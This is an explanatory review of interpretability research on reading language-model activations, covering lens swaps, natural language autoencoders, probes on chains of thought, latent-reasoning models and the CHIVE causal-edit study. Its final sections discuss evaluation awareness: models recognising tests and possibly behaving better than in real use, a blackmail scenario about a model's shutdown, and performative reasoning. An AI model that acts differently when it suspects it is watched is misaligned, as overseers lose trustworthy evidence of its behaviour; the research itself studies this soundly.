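In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered "8". When they swapped the "spider" component of the activations for an "ant" component, the answer changed to "6".

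The swap changes an activation h to

h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V holds the two J-lens vectors, c is the pair of weights that best describes h in terms of them, and σ exchanges the two weights. If h has a weight of 0.6 on "spider" and 0.1 on "ant", the swap subtracts 0.5 of the "spider" vector, adds 0.5 of the "ant" vector, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

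Neel Nanda considers two other explanations for such results. The model might add a general "Frenchness" direction to a "capital city" direction and get Paris, without working out the country first. Or the vectors for France and Paris might overlap, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. If either explanation were right, swapping the country and swapping the capital should start to work at about the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept started to work earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda finds this convincing, although in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

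The effect also doesn't depend on having found the concept with the lens. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

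Some of the intermediate steps are decisions rather than facts. In one experiment, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat or switch. Both options were in the prompt, but only the appropriate one was strong in the lens readout. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" components reversed the model's choice in both directions. Nanda has no good alternative explanation for this result.

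### Arithmetic in successive layers

For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers were missing from the readout in the first third of the network, then rose together until they separated at around layer 71, on a scale of 0 to 100. 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the numbers affected the result at the same depths. Nanda notes that concept vectors made by averaging activations, without the lens, gave the same order. Since the researchers sampled only 25 layers, the boundaries may be less sharp than they look.

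The model seems to depend less on this internal workspace when it can write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. On school mathematics problems, the same removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

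### Where the model uses the step

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) independently tested the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, by editing one activation at a time. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas" and again at the last token, shortly before "Austin" appears. Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). Across many cities, swaps at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. But the model did not use the state or country at the last token, although it was readable there. A readable intermediate step may therefore be a leftover copy, and only an edit can show whether the model uses it.

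A failed swap is harder to interpret. On questions about antonyms and translations, J-lens swaps worked at most 1% of the time. Replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the new word worked 80–88% of the time, so the activation did contain what the model needed. At these words, the J-lens often gave formatting tokens instead of the word itself. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts works well for names but badly for words with many senses.

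### Tokens that name an operation

Intermediate results such as "Texas" and "42" are variables, which are values that the model stores on the way to an answer. Nanda and two junior researchers found four Chinese tokens in Qwen 3.6 27B on ambiguous text, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens may not be variables.

One example is the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The words could be prose, but the break suggests a song or poem. The four tokens appeared at the break, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the four tokens mostly disappeared and the genre appeared earlier. The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, tweets and wordplay, and much less often in Wikipedia articles.

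Nanda's best guess is that the tokens represent a procedure for resolving ambiguity. If so, the lens was showing an operation that the model had started, as well as the values it worked with. Suppressing the tokens made the model worse at working out the context, but the intervention could simply have disrupted the model. The tokens might also be a sign of confusion or a by-product of resolving it. It is unclear whether the right genre usually follows them.

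### Competition mathematics without written steps

A description in sentences could in principle explain how the intermediate values fit together, which a list of tokens can't do. Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce such explanations. They gave open models about 900 competition problems, roughly two-thirds from US middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school ones. The models had to answer immediately. Ten worked examples showed the format, and each prompt repeated the problem five times, which helped the models a little. The NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer.

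Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description. They checked whether it gave the method, the intermediate values and a coherent route to the model's answer, and whether it identified the answer or explained a mistake. Gemma 3 27B solved 15% of the problems and Llama 3.3 70B solved 18%, so Hu and Greenblatt focused on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45.

Even on the easy problems, the descriptions often mentioned the model's answer but rarely singled it out from other candidates. Some contained a plausible method or intermediate value, usually among irrelevant ones, and few gave a coherent solution. The results were similar for Gemma and Llama, and much worse for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of the best cases, where Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description gave the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2.

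But the verbalizer could have made up such a solution by recovering the problem and the likely answer from the activation, then filling in a standard method from its own knowledge. Hu and Greenblatt found that the real descriptions did not reconstruct the activations better than one would expect from invented reasoning. Descriptions also tended to be more coherent when the model's answer was right. This could happen if the verbalizer were reading the model's actual reasoning, but also if it were inventing the reasoning, because it is easier to invent a route to a right answer than to a wrong one.

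Some evidence suggests that the verbalizer is not purely inventing the reasoning it describes. Its descriptions got many of the problems' mathematical details wrong, so it could not have calculated the right intermediate values from its own restatement alone. However, it may recover more of the problem than it writes down.

Wrong answers are a better test, because a standard solution doesn't lead to them. Of 763 descriptions that came before wrong answers on the full set, only two explained the mistake reasonably clearly. In one problem, Gemma had to find the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned "Carmichael" numbers, of which 561 is the smallest, and a search for the smallest pseudoprime (a composite number that passes a test for primes). When the researchers edited the description to refer to powers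 of two and steered with the difference, Gemma gave the right answer.

Three controls make this less impressive. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer. When Gemma was asked to invent a description from the same information, it mentioned "Carmichael" in 3 of 10 attempts. And on 65 problems chosen as promising candidates, steering with the problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, while steering with an edit from another problem corrected 10. Almost any disturbance seems to correct some mistakes, so the correction doesn't show that the description was right about the cause.

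The NLAs may also have been reading Gemma's activations before it had chosen its answer. They use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In a small experiment, linear probes on the last layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time, but probes on the NLAs' layer did no better than always guessing "1".

A related test by Bazzani and Mossing has the same difficulty. They told Qwen3-8B to answer problems from the MATH benchmark with just a number, and read the activation before the answer. A language model then judged whether the NLA's description mentioned a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula". This is the score that fell with longer training while reconstruction kept improving. Because the judge accepts any technique that fits the problem and the answer, a high score would not show that Qwen3-8B had used the technique described.

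### Tracing a rigged calculation

Researchers can check a description of a calculation with another method. In the rigged-calculator case from an earlier section, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to confirm that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance and preferred it to the tool's 492, as the NLA had suggested. Each connection in such a graph is a gradient-based estimate of how much changing one feature would affect another feature or the output.

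The NLA revealed the intermediate value 491 and suggested when the model had computed it. The attribution graph traced the route from that value to the answer, along with the competing route from the tool. Tracing an algorithm requires evidence of such routes, because two procedures can pass through the same values. The graph still doesn't show what rule led the model to use its own result over the tool's, or how it added the numbers.

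The descriptions also mentioned deception and awareness of an error, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model had noticed the discrepancy, not planned to deceive. Someone who read only the descriptions at that token could have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

### Knowing the answer before the reasoning ends

A model that writes out a chain of thought can also do reasoning that the text leaves out. To look for this, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final multiple-choice answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from partial chains of thought. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token when combining them.

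The study compared the probe with two other methods. One stops the model partway through its reasoning and makes it answer. The other asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the partial text and say whether the model has settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

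Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A gap near zero means the text and the activations reveal the answer at a similar rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there. The model sometimes went on to weigh every option in writing several times.

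Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. But not all of the text was performative. Steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization were about twice as common in the other responses as in the confident ones. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

Zahedi and colleagues applied lenses to Gemma and found that the results depended on the task in a similar way. Before the model had written any reasoning, the right answer was already the top word for 89–92% of questions that needed only recall, and for 39–63% of those that needed several steps. Wrong alternatives were the top word at most 5% of the time. In ordering puzzles, however, the answer appeared only as the model wrote its final steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found that, in mathematics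 and logic, confident readings of the answer were sparse and came mostly near the end of the chain of thought.

A probe may be able to read an answer that the model has not settled on. Just before a model writes a word, its activation has to contain the information needed to produce that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated this information from information about the final answer, using puzzles in which the model considers several candidates. They read the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one, and trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer.

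On Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, and the second only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. A probe for the final answer reached 85.7% accuracy, but only one token before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens earlier, it was at chance. The probe detected even a weak artificial final-answer signal that the researchers added to the activations, so the low score probably wasn't due to an insensitive probe.

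This doesn't overturn the results on factual questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU in thinking mode, they could read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the probe at once, so they don't know which change reversed the result. A likely reason is that a model can often recall the answer to a factual question immediately but has to work through the puzzles. In an earlier test, Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance on such puzzles without written reasoning.

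Patching can show whether an activation from the chain of thought contains enough information to produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* patched such activations into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B produced the right answer, so most positions in a chain of thought don't carry a usable solution by themselves.

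### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models don't write their reasoning as text. Models trained with Coconut or CODI feed the last layer's activation back in as the next input, without first turning it into a token. They repeat this a fixed number of times and then write the answer. Developers might adopt this approach because a vector can carry more information than a token, but it leaves no chain of thought to read.

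*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025) examined a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, which reasons in six vectors instead of written steps. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third reasoning vector and 16 at the fifth. Across 1,000 similar problems, the two intermediate values had high probability at these positions, even when the final answer was wrong.

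Patching confirmed that the model used the intermediate values stored in its reasoning vectors. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, while an average from problems with different values lowered it. Replacing only the fifth vector left most answers unchanged, but it produced the answer that fitted the new value clearly more often than a random replacement did. The researchers then blurred the numbers in the prompt, and the model almost never answered correctly. Putting back the original reasoning vectors, or substitutes from other problems with the same intermediate values, raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact prompt.

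*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the reasoning vectors, so the vectors contained little reasoning to interpret. On arithmetic problems, the vectors did matter. The researchers listed the ten most likely tokens at each vector and searched these lists, along with the numbers in the question, for a complete known solution. They found one in 65–93% of correctly answered problems and 24–36% of wrongly answered ones. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up only 2–8% of the time.

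That search requires knowing the solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method, which proposes calculations that could explain the numbers in the readout and then tests them. Suppose a vector's readout is 30, and the question mentions 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each. If the vector stores 10 × 3, changing the question to 6 crosswords should change the readout to 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, this method found a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three. Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower on the larger Llama model, while CODI's rate hardly changed with model size.

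Longer problems may also be harder to follow. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found such models encoded the intermediate states in tasks with fewer than three steps.

Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, can also do more computation without writing more text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of a response, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758. But across different questions, surface features of the text predicted correctness about as well. Predicting correctness is also much easier than recovering the reasoning steps.

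The results from CODI and Coconut may be readable largely because of how these models are trained. Both train on written solutions, and CODI is trained to reason in words and in vectors at the same time, which probably keeps its vectors close to ordinary number tokens. If a model learned to reason in vectors during its main training, or through reinforcement learning without written examples, it would be under less pressure to store its steps in that form, and the logit lens might return nonsense. The tests also used small models and problems with known, numerical steps, so researchers knew what to look for. In open-ended reasoning with an unfamiliar format, the intermediate steps would be harder to find and to recognize.

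## Do the readings explain why the model behaved as it did?

Finding the right intermediate value in an activation doesn't show that it led to the model's answer. A model can work out the right value, still hold it at the last layer, and write something else.

### A right answer that the model doesn't use

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a simple memory task. The prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then asks for the value of the first key. Qwen2.5-3B often gives the wrong value. With 256 filler tokens, a linear probe on the final-layer activations from these failed trials recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

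The right value was therefore still present just before the model chose a token. The unembedding matrix scores each token along a fixed direction, and the model may have stored the right value along other directions, or more weakly than the wrong one. Karim and colleagues describe the problem with a ratio:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the right value, H is the final activation, Y is the model's answer, and I measures how much information one quantity contains about another. If η is 1, the answer reflects all the information the activation contains about the right value. In the failed trials, η is close to 0.

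With 1,024 filler tokens, the model got 0 of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers restated the assignment every 128 tokens, so it could do the task under easier conditions. The tasks are artificial, and Karim and colleagues don't claim that the same fault explains every failure on long texts.

A single probe can also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* splits the direction of a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into sparse autoencoder features. The researchers told the model to answer factual questions falsely. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Even the features that mattered to both did not simply control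 whether the model answered honestly. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the answers became no more accurate.

### How an intervention can mislead

Interventions are the usual way to find out whether a model uses something, but one risk is that the edit puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a proof that steered activations fall outside the set that any prompt can produce. Falling outside that set isn't a problem in itself, since an edited activation would match a natural one exactly only by coincidence. But if the edited activation is far from any natural one, the later layers may respond in a way that reveals little about their normal behaviour.

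A failed intervention is also ambiguous. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that models had near-perfect information about a task in their activations but did not always act on it. Steering at standard strength gave no net improvement, and even strong steering corrected fewer than a quarter of the errors the models had missed. The models may not use that information, or adding a vector may be a poor way to change it.

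A successful intervention can mislead by waking a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit holds x and alone determines the output. The first also holds x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

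Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches in a value from a run with input 5, where h = (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and 0 in the second, and projecting this difference onto the direction adds 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch used the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, but the researcher could easily conclude from the output that the network carries its input along this direction.

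Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands milk to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. They searched inside one MLP layer for a direction that would change this answer, and patching along the best one removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But patching the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. When they left out the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, patching along the rest removed only 13.5%.

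They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion, and a direction they found there kept most of its effect in a similar test. This gives some reassurance about the previous section's swaps of intermediate steps, which edit the residual stream, but it doesn't rule the problem out.

### Turning a reward into a penalty

Steering with an edited description raises the same questions. In the reward experiment described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. Steering with the difference produced more of the odd numbers the user had asked for than steering with a random vector.

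The researchers averaged the differences from five edited descriptions into one steering vector and added it only at the token that ended the reward formula. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. Every answer was still a number, so the steering had not made the model incoherent.

The random vector makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have worked. However, the model always gave odd numbers when the prompt contained no reward formula, so the edit might have restored odd numbers by weakening the model's representation of the formula, without making it treat even numbers as penalized. A stricter control would edit a different part of the formula's description.

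Raising the reward in the prompt made even answers much more common, which supports the idea that the reward mattered. But the behaviour is brittle, since numerical details of how the computer runs the model also changed the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the setting a toy one.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested reading methods on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

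1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. Opus edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. For each edit, the model gives 30 new answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the yes-or-no question to each.
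4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep only the well-supported ones.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script with the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57% of answers. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained the inputs helped only a little. Gemma therefore seems to have made the error because of the input names.

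An investigation costs about one or two dollars. Since a language model writes the explanations, some are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Karvonen and colleagues therefore judge the reading tools only by the measured effects of the edits.

### Could the reading tools predict the results?

Karvonen and colleagues gave a second AI agent a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The agent had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. In the true claims, the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and in the false ones by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because Opus had considered each edit worth testing.

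Some agents had only the transcript, while others could also use one reading tool up to five times. An activation oracle answered the agent's questions about a chosen part of the transcript. An NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call. A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 strongest features, with their labels, at each of up to 32 tokens. The agents could not steer or patch the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict.

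On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, three different predicting agents had these AUROCs:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript-only baseline, and Gemini did considerably worse with two of them. The tools gave no benefit on Qwen3-8B either, with or without a written chain of thought. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

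### Why the tools didn't help

The agents made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code from a decompiler (a program that turns compiled software back into source code). The agent with only the transcript thought the surrounding decompiler output had caused the mistake. The NLA's descriptions repeated the wrong explanation at every token and never mentioned decompilers, so the agent with the NLA correctly predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding output.

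In another case, the NLA's descriptions misled the agent. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. The descriptions were related to the name but did not indicate where Gemma had got it.

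The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues found explicit statements in the NLA descriptions that one had caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. Agents with the NLA were also more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Their accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

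The earlier audits in which such tools helped were of models specially trained to have quirks. A secret word, for example, stands out in a reading because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it seems unremarkable when it appears in a reading.

Reading tools might still help by suggesting causes to test, as the NLA did when Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. To check how much the NLA had contributed, Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from the NLA paper and asked them to guess the causes. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an auditor could often have thought of these hypotheses without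 the NLA.

### Training models to predict themselves

The researchers then used CHIVE's results to train models to predict their own behaviour. In each example, the model sees one of its own responses, followed by a claim about an edit to the prompt, and must answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both improved greatly, including on whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, a type of question they had not trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts without this training, and their AUROC on new CHIVE investigations was within 0.03 of its score.

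A model could do this by examining its own internal state or by learning general patterns in its behaviour. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse test gave the same result. The training therefore seems to have taught patterns that any capable model can learn.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognizing when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weakest models benefited but the strongest did worse, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

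### Did a hint cause the mistake?

Bazzani and Mossing studied a narrower causal question, using an NLA on Qwen3-8B. Each prompt has 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the misleading square and ask again. The square influenced Qwen if it now answers correctly, and did not if it repeats the mistake.

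The test has 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the NLA's description at the final square and estimates the probability that the hint influenced Qwen. In an earlier test with similar prompts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked only whether the squares marked right answers, which is a fact about the text. The answer in the new test depends on what Qwen would have done with a different prompt.

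This is one of the tests on which longer training did not help, and changes to the NLA that raised most other scores made no difference here either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances, and they cite CHIVE as support. If so, the descriptions may already include all of that information.

### Missing from the activations, or missed by the tools?

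Activations may not contain the information needed to explain a model's answer. A hint causes an answer if the model would have answered differently without it, but an activation comes from only one run. It may contain both the hint and the chosen answer without any sign of what the model would otherwise have answered, and the rule connecting the hint to the answer may exist only in the weights. But when Opus 4.6 received a false result from a calculator, its activations also contained the answer it had worked out itself, so this information isn't always missing.

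The self-prediction test offers some further support. Qwen had its own activations available while it read the transcript, and Llama didn't have them. If those activations had contained useful clues that training could easily bring out, Qwen should have done better than Llama. But Karvonen and colleagues suggest that both models may still have been learning general patterns, and that Qwen might gain an advantage with more data. They can't explain why Belinda Li and colleagues found such an advantage on planted hints with the same two models.

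The tools are more likely to be at fault than the agents, since three strong models failed in the same way and extensive prompting did not help. The tools were not trained to report causes, and their descriptions contain many errors. Karvonen and colleagues propose training them on CHIVE's data. If a tool trained this way beat an identical model trained only on the transcripts, the activations would have to contain useful information that the text doesn't. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

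CHIVE also studies fairly simple behaviours whose causes someone can find by editing a prompt. In a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls CHIVE a fair test and says the result lowered their confidence in the tools. But they had expected the tools to help most where a good prompt edit is hard to make. For example, it is hard to write a safety test that gives a model a chance to cause serious harm and still looks real.

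Anthropic uses these tools in its published safety assessments and sometimes reports that a model saw a forbidden action as legitimate. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it not seen the action as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" and, where possible, checking them by changing the prompt or the activations.

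## Can the readings reveal what a model recognises but does not say?

Activations can contain a judgement that a model has made but left out of its answer, though they may contain little about what the model would do in other circumstances. Auditors particularly want to detect evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the results too reassuring. Researchers mostly detect this awareness when the model mentions it in writing.

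One of Anthropic's safety tests puts a model in a simulated workplace, where it learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail Kyle. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

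### Checking a reading without an answer key

When researchers plant a secret word or a hidden objective in a model, they know what a reading should show. They have no such record of whether a model judged a situation to be a test, so they cannot compare that phrase with the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, and checked whether the readings changed in the same direction. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic.

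To score a transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded each description for evaluation awareness. If any of the 50 showed it, the researchers counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

The grader had to separate references to a test of the model from descriptions of a task's format or subject. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness because GPQA is a benchmark, but a mention of an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The standard is generous, because a model could recognize the style of a benchmark question without concluding anything about its own situation.

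### What the three changes did

The researchers compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with a control set of 50 transcripts of real use, taken from Anthropic employees' sessions with the coding tool Claude Code. The method detected awareness of being evaluated in two of the control transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It detected awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any. The model voiced awareness in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

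With only 50 control transcripts, the true rate in real coding sessions could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scored just above 5% is therefore not clearly different from real use.

For the steering test, the researchers took the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and subtracted those on a matched prompt without that statement. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations when they added the resulting vector and fell on all six when they subtracted it. This happened even on question sets such as MMLU, where the model voiced no awareness.

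Claude then rewrote the user prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The rewriting and the comparison with real use both change the text, so an NLA that only guessed from the text could pass both. Steering doesn't change the prompt, so it is better evidence that the NLA is reading the activations. But steering adds the idea of a test to the activations artificially, so it can't show how often the idea arises by itself. The results are most consistent with the NLA detecting some unspoken awareness, though nobody knows how often.

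A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model answering a follow-up question can reread the whole transcript and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. They accept that probes could also avoid both problems.

### Missed awareness on the blackmail test

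On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own responses did. Sampling is part of the reason, because a response can run to thousands of tokens and 50 random tokens may miss the short passage that mentions a test. But the descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right next to that passage, which more sampling would not fix. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

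The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description had an independent 0.45% chance of being flagged, reading 50 tokens would mark 20% of transcripts as aware and reading 200 would mark 59%, with no change in the model. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the time the model thinks it is being tested. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

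### The Jacobian lens as a second measure

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats these checks with the Jacobian lens, which needs no language model to write or grade descriptions. The score at a token is

s = average log p(test words) − average log p(control words)

where p is the probability that the lens gives a word. The test words are just "fictional" and "simulation", and the controls are a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The researchers average the score over the middle layers.

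The score rose and fell with steering on all six evaluations. The realistic rewrites lowered it on all eleven, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored above the Claude Code sessions, and ten scored above ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

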